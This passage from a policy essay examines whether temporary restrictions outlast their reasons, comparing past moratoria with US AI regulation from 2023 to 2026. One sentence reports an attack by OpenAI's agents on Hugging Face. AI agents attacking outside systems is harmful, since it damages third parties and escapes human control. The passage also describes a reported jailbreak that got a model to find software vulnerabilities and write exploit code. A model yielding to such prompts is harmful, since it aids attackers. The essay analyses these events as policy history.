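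The risk that a pause lasts longer than intended also depends on who imposes it. Bostrom worries least about a leading developer that pauses only for as long as its head start allows, because the pause ends when a rival catches up. A government moratorium can last longer, particularly if it grows out of a mass movement that treats superintelligence as shameful. He thinks a tightly enforced international ban is the most likely to become permanent, since development couldn't continue anywhere. The features that make a pause effective also make it harder to end, which is awkward for its supporters.

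### Whether a narrow trigger escapes the argument

Barnett was writing about long, general moratoria. He was unsure about brief ones, and open to licences for powerful AI and compulsory liability insurance. Much of his case doesn't carry over to a trigger tied to one capability, such as Karnofsky's example of a model that can guide a novice through making a biological weapon. A developer that can meet the conditions goes on training, so no overhang builds up. Testers can attack the safeguards to see whether they hold, without having to prove whether an AI has hidden goals. Checking whether a company's chatbot answers questions about pathogens doesn't require inspecting computers around the world. The lost benefits are mostly answers to harmless biology questions that the filters block by mistake. However, if the developer can't build the safeguards, the same trigger leads to a pause, and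 these advantages disappear.

Fear of blame could still keep the filters in place. An executive who removed them would get little thanks, and the public would hold the decision against them after an attack. Anthropic kept its 2025 biological safeguards without clear evidence that they were needed. That may well have been right, because the filters are far less burdensome than a pause.

Other triggers concern one capability but restrict most of what a leading developer does. For example, if a model that can automate AI research triggers a halt in training, ending the halt may depend on showing that the next model won't get out of control. Barnett's argument applies almost fully to such cases.

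A narrow restriction could also make a broad one easier to impose. A government that had once halted a model over biological weapons would have inspectors, a legal precedent and a public used to the idea, and it could use these to restrict AI over some other fear. Higgs gives an example of a wartime power later used for a different purpose. In 1917 Congress let the president control dealings in gold and foreign currency under a law about trading with the enemy. In March 1933, in peacetime, Franklin Roosevelt used that law to close the country's banks.

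## What became of temporary restrictions in other fields

If the ratchet critique is right, restrictions that governments or scientists meant to be temporary should often have outlasted the reasons for them. Critics who warn of an indefinite AI pause cite some restrictions that ended and some that didn't, and several of these cases seem different when examined closely.

### Recombinant DNA, 1974

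In July 1974 a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked scientists everywhere to stop certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different species. The group feared that a common gut bacterium might acquire genes for toxins, antibiotic resistance or cancer, though no accident had happened. The pause would last until an international conference had assessed the hazards. Many scientists protested, but according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, all of them complied.

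The conference met at Asilomar in California in February 1975, about seven months later. The participants decided, though not unanimously, that the work should go ahead under strict guidelines. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded most of this research in the United States, issued guidelines in July 1976. These assigned each type of experiment a level of containment, from ordinary laboratory practice up to airlocks, protective clothing and a shower before leaving. For some work, scientists also had to use bacteria so weakened that only about one in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory.

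The pause therefore gave way to fairly demanding rules. But the guidelines included a provision for amending them, and within a few years experience showed that the dangers were minimal. Congress considered several bills on the subject but passed none, and NIH relaxed the rules substantially in 1979 and again in the 1980s, which makes the case a very strong precedent for conditional restrictions.

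The guidelines have never gone away, though. In August 2026, 50 years after the first version, NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposed a replacement that would reduce the administrative burden on low-risk research but cover all biohazards. The current guidelines apply only to work with recombinant or synthetic genetic material. The additions listed in NIH's summary of the changes (2026) include toxins, prions and natural pathogens that cause human disease. Rules can evidently get lighter for the work that prompted them while spreading to other work. Ratchet critics predict that spread, although it would be odd for a laboratory safety policy to cover a harmless modified bacterium and leave out natural anthrax.

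### Gain-of-function research, 2014 to 2026

Gain-of-function research alters a pathogen in ways that can make it more harmful or more contagious, often to learn how a pandemic might start. In October 2014, federal agencies stopped new funding for such work on influenza, SARS and MERS viruses. NIH's *Funding Pause for Certain Types of Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2014) cited a series of safety incidents at government laboratories. The U.S. Government (2014) said the pause would end when officials adopted a policy. Advisers would deliberate for about six months, and officials would then take another three to write the policy. They hoped to finish in less than a year.

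The U.S. pause on funding gain-of-function research lasted 38 months. It held up 21 publicly funded projects, according to Scientific American's *U.S. Lifts Moratorium on Funding Controversial, High-Risk Virus Research*. In December 2017, NIH's *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects* replaced the pause with a review of each project before funding. The review was much less restrictive but applied to more research, covering work that might enhance any pathogen capable of causing a pandemic rather than only the three kinds of virus the pause had named.

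The restriction, which in 2018 would have looked temporary but late to end, returned in May 2025 when an executive order suspended federal funding again. That suspension led to a ban in July 2026. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) prohibits federal funding for work that could seriously harm society by producing any of seven results, such as making a biological agent more transmissible, harder to treat or able to infect new hosts. Projects that only might produce such a result need independent review first. Scientists and institutions that break the rules can lose federal life sciences funding for up to five years.

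The ban has no expiry date, though the White House science office must review it at least every four years. Officials will also explore restrictions on privately funded research. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reports that the American microbiologists' society argued the broad categories would make it harder for the country to respond to outbreaks.

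The 2025 suspension, much like the 2014 pause, was to last until agencies had new rules and a review body in place. The new rules allowed the work case by case after the 2014 pause, but banned the most dangerous part of it after the 2025 suspension. A condition like this guarantees that somebody will decide whether to lift the restriction, but not that they will lift it.

The ban isn't clear evidence of a ratchet, because an enhanced virus could still escape from a laboratory. Scientists still dispute whether Covid-19 began in one. But the case does show that a restriction can return in a broader form. Donald Trump was president both when NIH lifted the pause and when the government suspended funding again about seven and a half years later.

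### Germany's three months

On 14 March 2011, three days after an earthquake and tsunami wrecked the Fukushima nuclear plant in Japan, the German government announced a three-month moratorium. It suspended the country's seven oldest reactors while experts reviewed the safety of every plant. An eighth reactor was already off the grid. The review had a deadline, but nobody had said which findings would allow the reactors to restart.

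In May, the government's reactor safety advisers reported that German plants appeared better prepared than Fukushima for flooding and loss of power. Further tests found no consistent weakness linked to a plant's age or design. But a separate ethics commission concluded that people's perception of the risks of nuclear power had changed, even if the risks themselves had not. It recommended giving up nuclear power within a decade, according to the German Environment Ministry's *Developments in Germany following the nuclear disaster in Japan*. Parliament agreed by a large majority on 30 June. The eight reactors never restarted, and the last three in the country closed in April 2023.

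Among the moratoria, Germany's nuclear moratorium best supports critics who say temporary restrictions become permanent, because the plants stayed closed even though reassuring evidence arrived on schedule. But Germany had already decided in 2002 to abandon nuclear power. *After Fukushima*, published by the federal office for nuclear waste safety (BASE), explains that the 2002 law banned new plants and limited existing ones to an average life of about 32 years. A later government extended their lives in December 2010, and the 2011 law cancelled that extension. The moratorium therefore helped restore a nine-year-old policy that had partly lapsed for only a few months.

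One of the reactors' owners challenged the forced closure of its Biblis plant, and Germany's highest administrative court found the closure unlawful, according to World Nuclear News' *German nuclear shutdown unlawful*. The authorities had not given the owner a hearing before ordering it, and the ministry had also exceeded its discretion, according to Power Magazine. By then parliament had passed the phase-out, so the owner could seek damages but could not restart the reactors.

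Chancellor Friedrich Merz now regrets the phase-out but calls it irreversible, according to Brussels Signal's *Merz says Germany’s nuclear phaseout ‘irreversible’ but experts disagree* (2026). Some former plant managers wrote to him in June 2026 to argue that the recently closed plants could run again, citing a report that up to 14 reactors were worth modernising. But World Nuclear News' *Former managers call for restart of German nuclear power plants* (2026) adds that crews are already dismantling the plants, and that even the letter's signatories admit the operators have no interest in restarting them under current rules. A government that changes its mind can't easily restore dismantled plants. A pause in AI training would be easier to undo in this respect, since the chips and existing models would still be there.

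### Human cloning and germline editing

California adopted a five-year moratorium on cloning human beings in 1997, after Scottish scientists announced the birth of Dolly, a cloned sheep, that February. The legislature made the ban permanent in 2002, shortly before it was due to expire. In 1999 Israel adopted a five-year ban on both human cloning and germline editing, which makes genetic changes that a child's descendants can inherit. Its parliament has renewed the ban several times.

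The United States restricts germline editing through its budget. Since December 2015, Congress has included a clause in its annual spending law that stops the Food and Drug Administration from considering any trial in which doctors would start a pregnancy with an edited embryo. The clause lapses unless Congress renews it, and Congress has kept renewing it. In 2019 a House subcommittee left it out, but the full committee put it back within weeks.

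An expiry date doesn't end a restriction that almost everyone still wants. But these laws provide little evidence of whether restrictions last longer than the reasons for them, because the reasons for these ones still apply. Many cloned animals die before or soon after birth. When He Jiankui announced the first gene-edited babies in 2018, other scientists condemned him partly because nobody knew what else the editing might have changed.

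Lawmakers have exempted some activities from bans when a group had a strong interest in them. California's permanent ban on human reproductive cloning still let scientists clone embryos for research. Britain bars clinics from implanting genetically altered embryos, but in 2015, after a campaign by researchers and affected families, Parliament let clinics replace faulty mitochondria, the parts of a cell that supply its energy. By July 2025, doctors had reported eight births from the procedure.

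### Nuclear power in the United States

The United States never declared a moratorium on nuclear power, though the Nuclear Regulatory Commission stopped issuing operating licences after the accident at Three Mile Island in March 1979 and resumed in 1980. Critics complain instead about the ordinary rules, which they think tightened until hardly anyone could afford to build a plant.

Their favourite example is the rule that operators must keep radiation doses "as low as reasonably achievable", or ALARA. An ordinary safety limit only requires operators to stay below a set number, but ALARA requires them to go as far below it as is practical, given the available technology and its cost. Regulators assume that every dose carries some risk, in proportion to its size, so no dose is low enough to rule out further reductions. If a better filter comes on the market, using it may become reasonable,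 and therefore required. Jack Devanney's *Why Nuclear Power Has Been a Flop* (2020) argues that this can use up any saving. If nuclear power becomes cheaper than coal, its operators can afford more protection, and regulators can keep asking for more until the cost advantage is gone.

A fixed price for reducing doses would stop this. In 1975 the NRC adopted an interim figure of $1,000 per person-rem for equipment that cuts releases from reactors. (A person-rem is a dose of one rem to one person, or a thousandth of a rem to each of a thousand people.) If a filter costs $500,000 and prevents 100 person-rem, it costs $5,000 per person-rem, so the operator doesn't have to install it. If the filter's price falls to $90,000, or $900 per person-rem, the operator does. The rule tightens as technology gets cheaper, but only until the next reduction costs more than the set price.

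The NRC raised its standard figure to $2,000 in 1995 and $5,200 in 2022, which roughly matches inflation since 1975. By that measure, ALARA has not become stricter. An inspector could still treat "reasonable" as whatever the best plant has achieved, and then cost would not limit what the rule requires. But many of the requirements that made plants expensive were unrelated to ALARA and covered earthquakes, fires, burst pipes, and documentation that every part met the standard.

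People on both sides of the nuclear debate blamed regulation for rising costs. Charles Komanoff, a critic of the industry, studied 46 reactors for *Power Plant Cost Escalation* (1981) and found that the real cost of construction per unit of capacity rose by 142 percent between 1971 and 1978. He thought regulators had a good reason to tighten the rules, because as the number of reactors grew, each had to be safer to keep the total risk from rising. Bernard Cohen, a physicist who supported nuclear power, was much more critical of the regulators. In *The Nuclear Energy Option* (1990), he reported that new requirements in the 1970s had increased the steel used in a plant of the same output by 41 percent, concrete by 27 percent, piping by 50 percent and electrical cable by 36 percent.

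More recent research finds a larger role for other causes. Eash-Gates and colleagues broke down American construction costs over five decades in *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (2020). More than half the increase between 1976 and 1987 came from "soft" costs outside the reactor hardware, such as supervising workers. The cost of the containment building more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, and safety rules explained only part of that. Labour productivity at recent plants was as little as a thirteenth of what the industry had expected.

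These categories don't fully separate the effects of regulation from other causes. If a new rule takes effect halfway through construction, workers may stand idle while engineers redraw the plans, and the delay then appears in the accounts as extra supervision and low productivity. Regulation could therefore account for considerably more of the increase than researchers can trace to particular safety rules.

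Comparing countries gives a little evidence about why American reactors became more expensive to build. *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus, 2016) covers 349 reactors in seven countries. American costs rose steeply, but costs in many other countries rose much more slowly, and in South Korea they fell. Most countries with reactors apply some version of ALARA, so the principle alone can't explain the American record. The way American regulators applied it might help explain the difference, as might the American habit of building many different designs.

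American regulators are now under orders to loosen the rules. In May 2025 President Trump told the NRC to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months, to reconsider both ALARA and the assumption behind it, and to finish rewriting its regulations by November 2026. In January 2026 the Department of Energy, which supervises its own laboratories and some experimental reactors, moved to drop ALARA from its rules. This counts against the idea that such rules can never loosen, but ratchet critics can fairly point out that the change took about half a century. Reactors take years to build, so it's too early to tell from construction costs how much the old rules mattered.

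### Statistical tests of the ratchet

Researchers have also looked for Higgs's ratchet across many crises. In *War Making and State Making* (1985), Karen Rasler and William Thompson examined long records of spending and tax revenue in several major powers, including Britain and the United States. They modelled how each series normally moved, then tested whether a war had raised it temporarily or permanently. The largest wars tended to raise spending and revenue permanently, while smaller ones mostly didn't.

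Whether a crisis leads to tighter or looser regulation depends on the kind of crisis. Abdul Abiad and Ashoka Mody, in *Financial Reform* (2005), scored how freely banks and financial markets could operate in 35 countries from 1973 to 1996, then tested which events came before a change. Banking crises set deregulation back, while balance-of-payments crises, in which a country runs short of foreign currency, sped it up. Bjørnskov and Rode's study of 69 countries found that the response to a slump also depended on who was in power.

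These results make an automatic ratchet unlikely, but they are a poor test of the claim about AI. Government spending can return to normal while a ban on one technology stays in force, and an index of financial rules wouldn't include that ban. A better test would need a long list of temporary restrictions, with the date and reason for each and what happened afterwards.

### Why some restrictions ended

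| Restriction | Stated end | Who wanted it lifted | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | An international conference | Many of the affected scientists | Guidelines, later relaxed |
| Gain-of-function funding, 2014 | A new policy, within a year | Many virologists | Case-by-case review after 38 months |
| Gain-of-function funding, 2025 | New rules and a review body | Many microbiologists | Ban on the most dangerous work |
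| German reactors, 2011 | Three months | The reactors' owners | Permanent closure |
| Human cloning in California, 1997 | Five years | Hardly anyone | Permanent ban |
| US germline editing trials, 2015 | One year, renewable | A few researchers and patients | Repeated renewal |

All six restrictions had written terms for ending, so having such terms can't explain why some ended and others lasted. The terms set a date or a procedure, but none named a finding that would require anyone to lift the restriction, which is what an AI developer would want from an exit criterion. Germany came closest to testing such a criterion because it commissioned a safety review, but it never promised to act on the result.

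Having a rule to replace the restriction looks more important. Biologists could resume work in 1975 because they had agreed on rules that fell between no limits and a ban, and the 2017 review of virus research served the same purpose. Nobody has found a comparably safe way to clone a person. It's hard to tell cause from effect, though, because people who want a restriction to end have a reason to devise a replacement. Germany could have required upgrades to its reactors and kept them running, but its politicians preferred to close them.

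Temporary restrictions also tended to end when they faced organised opposition. Scientists whose own experiments had stopped helped decide how the 1974 moratorium would end, while almost nobody lobbied for human cloning. Germany is an exception, because the reactors' owners were large companies with good lawyers and still lost to public opinion. AI developers would be far richer opponents of a pause than would-be cloners were of the cloning bans, so those bans are probably a bad guide to how long a pause would last. But a pause that followed a frightening accident and had strong public support could become permanent, as the German reactor shutdowns did.

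Six cases chosen because people remember them can't show how often temporary restrictions become permanent. Suppose governments had declared 100 moratoria, and 90 had lapsed with little notice. A writer who remembered five that lapsed and five that lasted would conclude that half became permanent, when only a tenth did. The estimate could also be too low, if people forget minor restrictions that nobody bothered to repeal.

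It is not always clear whether a temporary restriction ended or became permanent. The 1958 moratorium on nuclear tests collapsed in 1961, when the Soviet Union resumed testing and the United States soon followed. Some critics still list it among the restrictions that became permanent because a 1963 treaty banned tests above ground, but that treaty left underground tests legal. The classification can also depend on the year. In 2018, gain-of-function research would have counted as a pause that ended, and in late 2010, German nuclear power would have counted as a restriction that a new government had just relaxed.

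## Whether AI rules have tightened or loosened since 2023

American AI rules have changed direction several times since 2023, so they offer a small test of both critiques. The closest thing to a test of the charge that restrictions become permanent came in June 2026, when the federal government pushed two companies to hold back models they wanted to offer to the public. Both restrictions ended within three weeks, though some of what came with them has lasted.

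### A federal rule that an election removed

The first major US AI rule, President Joe Biden's *Executive Order 14110* of October 2023 (Federal Register, 2023), tightened the rules only lightly. Developers of the largest models had to report their training plans and safety test results to the government, but they didn't need permission to train or release anything. An article in Lawfare noted that the reporting threshold was higher than the computing power used to train any model that then existed. Officials were preparing for stronger models rather than responding to an accident.

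The order had no expiry date, but any later president could revoke it. Donald Trump did so in January 2025, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026). Another order that month, which Counsel Stack reproduces, called the policies it was revoking "barriers to American AI innovation".

The rule lasted less than fifteen months, so it is a poor example of a restriction that can only tighten. But it was repealed because voters had chosen a president who disliked it, and no finding about risk had changed. The repeal therefore won't reassure anyone who wants restrictions to end when the evidence improves.

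A deferral critic can fairly complain that the duty to report ended about 15 months before Anthropic unveiled Claude Mythos Preview, whose hacking ability alarmed Washington. Anthropic had been voluntarily giving government testers access to its models, which made the loss smaller.

Rules on exporting AI chips followed a different course. In January 2025 the policy analyst Dean Ball called them a case study in how "rules beget more rules" (Ball 2025). He was writing about the diffusion rule, a late Biden measure that extended earlier chip controls to most of the world. Four months later, just before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule. Most of the earlier controls stayed, so Ball was right that the rules had grown but too pessimistic about the newest one.

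### California's veto and the lighter laws that followed

California's SB 1047 would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and required them to be able to shut their models down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, objecting that it judged models by their size and cost and so might miss smaller ones that were just as dangerous. The veto stopped the strictest American proposal of the time, but it didn't loosen any existing rules because the bill had never been in force.

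A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. It requires developers of advanced models to publish risk assessments and safety disclosures, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers (Center Forward, 2026). Incident reports are due within 15 days, according to AlgeriaTech, and the law applies above 10²⁶ training operations, the same threshold as in Biden's order. It doesn't forbid the release of a dangerous model. Ball had opposed SB 1047 but supported SB 53, partly because the new "reasoning" models had impressed him. At least one sceptic therefore accepted more regulation as the evidence grew, as advocates of conditional strategies hope people will.

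New York passed a similar law in December 2025, with a shorter deadline for reporting incidents, and Illinois has followed. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* reviewed state bills up to June 2026 and found that the most demanding ones had failed, while modest ones that matched what companies already did had become law.

California's law has no expiry date. Starting in 2027, a state department must recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions, and an update could narrow or widen what the law covers.

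Ratchet critics see this as regulation spreading. R Street Institute's *AI Policy Contagion* cites a California rule on labelling AI-generated content. Newsom warned of "unintended consequences" and asked legislators to fix the rule before it took effect, but by then the idea had reached New York, Florida and Virginia. A state law can also spread even if no other state copies it. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* expects many developers to follow the strictest common standard wherever their customers live.

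At least one large developer wants the rules to spread. Gao (2026), in *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*, reports that OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, proposed getting California, New York and Illinois to adopt similar laws and then asking Congress to make them the national standard. A company that already publishes a safety framework loses little from a law that requires every company to publish one.

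The federal government has been pushing against state AI rules. In December 2025 Trump told agencies to challenge them, and the Justice Department later joined a lawsuit by the developer xAI against Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination. The law firm Pillsbury describes a bipartisan draft bill in Congress that would temporarily override some state AI laws.

The state rules have accumulated, as the ratchet critique predicts, but they are much weaker than the bill Newsom vetoed. They are mostly the process rules that Casper and colleagues want governments to adopt before the evidence is in. None has been in force for a full year, so it is not yet known whether they will lead to heavier restrictions.

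### The order of 2 June 2026

By spring 2026 the White House was moving toward more oversight of AI. Mythos Preview appeared in April, and in early May the government signed agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called this a sharp change from prioritizing rapid innovation.

An executive order was supposed to follow on 21 May. According to *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* (Mitchell, 2026), Trump put off signing it, reportedly after calls from David Sacks, his former AI adviser, and other technology leaders. He worried that the order "could have been a blocker" to America's lead over China (Washington Times, 2026). An earlier draft had asked developers to give the government access up to 90 days before release, and the final version cut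 this to 30 (SiliconANGLE, 2026). So officials responded to a clear warning within weeks, but the industry weakened the response before it took effect.

Trump's 2 June order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, sets up something close to an if-then commitment. Agencies had 60 days to devise classified tests of hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and may help choose those partners. An outsider therefore judges whether a model is covered, which is rare in company frameworks. But the trigger is secret, participation is voluntary, and the order doesn't describe what happens if the government finds something alarming. The order also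 has no expiry date, although it limits how long each review can last.

Some officials had earlier compared the planned oversight to an "FDA for AI", after the agency that approves medicines. Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* points out that both the May draft and the final order rejected that model. Nothing in the final order's section on frontier models authorises mandatory licensing or approval before release.

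That protection only prevents officials from using that section as the legal basis for a licence. The order doesn't forbid them to require one under another law, and a later section preserves agencies' existing powers. The Commerce Department used one of those powers ten days later.

### Eighteen days of export controls

Anthropic released two versions of a new model on 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a small group of organisations for defensive security work. On 12 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, in a letter that the company needed a licence to send either model abroad or give any foreign person in the United States access to it. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company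 Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the licence requirement was the first known American use of export controls of this kind.

An official told Axios, in a *Scoop* published on 12 June 2026, that another company had claimed to have jailbroken Mythos, or got around its safeguards. The administration had tried and failed to persuade Anthropic to pause the release. As an informal exit condition, the same official said the model had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its national security systems, perhaps within a few weeks, though nobody seems to have defined "hardened".

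Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that researchers at Amazon had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to weaker models. Several found the same vulnerabilities, and every model tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the technique had exposed no ability unique to Mythos.

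Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but it was right to ask whether attackers could get the same help from a model already on sale. If they can, withdrawing Fable 5 prevents very little harm. Officials restricted the model before examining that comparison.

The government lifted the restriction in stages. On 26 June it let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). On 30 June Lutnick wrote in a letter that a licence was "no longer required" for either model, as quoted in *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Cybersecurity News, 2026). Fable 5 returned the next day.

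By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time. According to Anthropic, government testers agreed that the safeguards were extraordinarily strong. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that the company had also agreed to look for security risks, help develop standards for future models and report malicious activity. Neither account gives hardened government systems as a reason for lifting the controls, so the controls ended on different terms from those the official had described. The Next Web adds that several outlets credited industry complaints and fear of foreign competitors, so it is hard to say how much the evidence mattered.

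On timing alone, the episode counts against the ratchet critique. The case for the restriction weakened, and the restriction ended after 18 days. But Higgs would look at what remained. The new classifier interrupts more harmless coding work than the old one did. Anthropic also promised to give the government expanded early access to its strongest models, staff to work alongside the testers, and computing power for their research. These promises may be good policy, and some extended what the company was already doing, but it made them while trying to get its main product back.

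### GPT-5.6 and the restriction that officials denied

On the day the government partly released Mythos 5, OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 but gave it only to a small group of partners. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) explains that the government had asked for this limit and knew who the partners were. OpenAI complied but wrote that such a process shouldn't become "the long-term default" because it kept the best tools from users and from people defending computer systems.

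OpenAI gave vaguer grounds than Anthropic. It found that the model did not reach the Critical threshold for hacking in its Preparedness Framework. In tests on two web browsers, the model found bugs and some of the building blocks of an attack, but didn't put together a complete attack by itself. OpenAI's own rules therefore allowed a release with safeguards. But OpenAI accepted that tests can't cover every way of using a model, and gave that uncertainty as a reason for a phased release.

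After further government testing and meetings, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to everyone on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. The Next Web's *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 to everyone after the US government signed off* (2026) called GPT-5.6 the first American frontier model cleared through a federal review. A White House official rejected that description, telling Axios for its July *Scoop* (2026) that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when to release their models.

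The official may have been right about the law, but OpenAI was deciding two weeks after Anthropic had turned down a similar request and lost its flagship model. The denial is also a problem for anyone worried about permanence, because nobody has to justify a restriction that doesn't officially exist, set an exit criterion for it or record that it has ended.

### Ball's case against improvised licensing

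Ball argued in June that American policy had swung from leaving companies alone to licensing them in opaque, improvised ways. He had served in Trump's White House and led the drafting of its 2025 AI Action Plan, so he wasn't an obvious critic of the administration.

*美国政府对前沿AI模型实施事实上的许可制度，GPT-5.6与Anthropic模型受限发布* (2026), published by the Chinese business site Huxiu, sets out the main objections to the US government's de facto licensing of frontier AI models. The first is that a voluntary framework had become an approval process that companies couldn't refuse, with no clear standard for passing it. The second is that an unexpected delay can upset the investment behind a frontier model, which costs a great deal to train and earns much of its return soon after release. The third is that a short list of approved users leaves out many people who could use the model to defend their own systems.

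Ball proposes a more formal system as a remedy. The federal government would turn the safety frameworks that companies already publish into national requirements, and government-certified independent auditors would check whether companies met them. A company that passed would be protected from some legal liability (a "safe harbour") and could compete for government contracts.

Under that system, a developer would know the requirements for releasing a model before training it. Both companies that the government had restricted asked for something similar. OpenAI wanted a "repeatable process", and Anthropic wanted strong regulation that applied equally to every frontier developer. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* (2026) warned that, until Congress acts, the government can suspend a flagship model with little notice.

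The weakness is that companies wrote these frameworks themselves and have loosened them when they became burdensome, so a federal version could make the loosened standards official. A safe harbour would also remove some of the legal pressure to exceed the standard. OpenAI would benefit from the protection, and Ball is now its Head of Strategic Futures, according to Buteau's *Lessons from Dean W. Ball*. His complaint about opacity is still strong, and what happened in August strengthened it.

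### A framework that only the participants could read

The White House finished its voluntary framework by the 1 August deadline but wouldn't disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The next day, Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would get the details. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia were among those that met officials on 4 August, and that the companies there agreed to the arrangement. Smaller developers objected to the secrecy.

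Gao adds that the framework covers only closed models, not those whose weights anyone can download. Shortly before the meeting, five Democratic senators asked the White House how it was assessing models and why it had restricted Anthropic's. Gioino (2026), in *Trump meets AI giants, Senate Dems decry ‘unpredictable’ governance*, reports that they complained the administration's approach was unclear. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

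Officials have a reasonable case for keeping the hacking tests secret, since a developer could train a model to do badly on a test it had seen. That doesn't explain why the procedure has to be secret too. If outsiders don't know the trigger, they can't tell whether the government ignored a model that met it or held back one that didn't, so they can't check either critique.

Secrecy also favours the companies that have read the rules. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that a coalition of left-wing and right-wing groups wants the framework published, and that open-source developers were largely left out of the preview. Large companies may have a reason to defend a process that they understand and their smaller rivals don't.

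### The autumn calls to slow down

In September several heads of AI companies asked for tighter limits on their own work. Amodei had already argued in June that policies which merely keep options open, such as transparency laws, were no longer enough. He wrote that the evidence of AI's power and risks had become "undeniable", and his main example was Mythos Preview. White's *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* summarises a September essay in which Amodei urged companies to improve their models more slowly. He had been persuaded by the prospect of AI systems improving themselves and by the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face. He thought even an extra year or two before models reached critical abilities would give researchers valuable time for alignment.

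His plan included a speed limit on development and asked companies to admit outside evaluators and coordinate on safety, first within democracies and later through international agreements. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported the call, though Hassabis thought parts of the plan needed more work. OpenAI agreed to give outside evaluators access much like an employee's. China's foreign ministry accused the American companies of fearmongering, and China had no plans to slow down. White also notes that Anthropic had decided not to submit its newest Mythos model to Britain's AI Security Institute for testing, so one voluntary check was weakening while the company called for stronger ones.

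Sacks replied that the companies were free to slow down whenever they liked. Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, reports that Sacks opposed what he saw as the plan's requests for an antitrust exemption, which he thought would let the companies "form a cartel", and for an approval process that would replace product liability. He believed the threat of lawsuits and market pressure already discipline developers.

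Sacks has a point that a company that wants everyone to slow down might also want protection from competitors and lawsuits. But liability makes a company pay after it has done harm, and no company could pay for a catastrophe large enough to bankrupt it. In his first answer, Sacks also ignores the risk that a company slowing down alone will fall behind, and Amodei was talking about a year or two, far longer than OpenAI's pauses that summer.

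Trump was more dismissive at first, calling fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax" on 14 September, according to the Associated Press' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026). But on 30 September, after a roundtable with him, six developers signed a White House commitment to independent audits and stronger internal controls. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes the outcome as continued self-regulation. In November Trump accepted the idea of guardrails, provided they didn't leave the United States far behind China, and later that month told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", as Reuters and Bloomberg reported.

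Some members of Congress want much stricter rules. In September Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which has not become law. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. The main objection is that the bill would criminalize existing AI, as *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026) argues in the libertarian magazine Reason.

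The list of precursor traits would stop developers some way short of superintelligence. If it includes things that existing models can do, the law would ban products already on sale. A supporter could reply that a ban that waits for unmistakable superintelligence would come too late. The ban on superintelligence itself is presumably meant to last. The pause on development would be conditional only if the law specified what evidence would require the new department to end it. Casar has since put more emphasis on a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI.

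### A swing in Washington and a slow build-up in the states

| Event | Direction | What prompted it | How it ended or could end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biden's order, October 2023 | Tighter | Expectation of stronger models | Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
| Veto of SB 1047, September 2024 | No change | Objections to judging models by size | Lighter laws followed |
| State frontier AI laws, from September 2025 | Tighter, mainly on disclosure | Stronger models and the failure of SB 1047 | Repeal or a federal override |
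| Trump's order, 2 June 2026 | Tighter, but voluntary | Mythos Preview | Reviews last up to 30 days; the order has no expiry date |
| Controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 12 June 2026 | Much tighter | A reported jailbreak | Lifted after 18 days |
| Limited preview of GPT-5.6, 26 June 2026 | Tighter | A government request | General release after 13 days |
| White House commitment, 30 September 2026 | Slightly tighter, not legally binding | Incidents and calls to slow down | Companies could stop complying |

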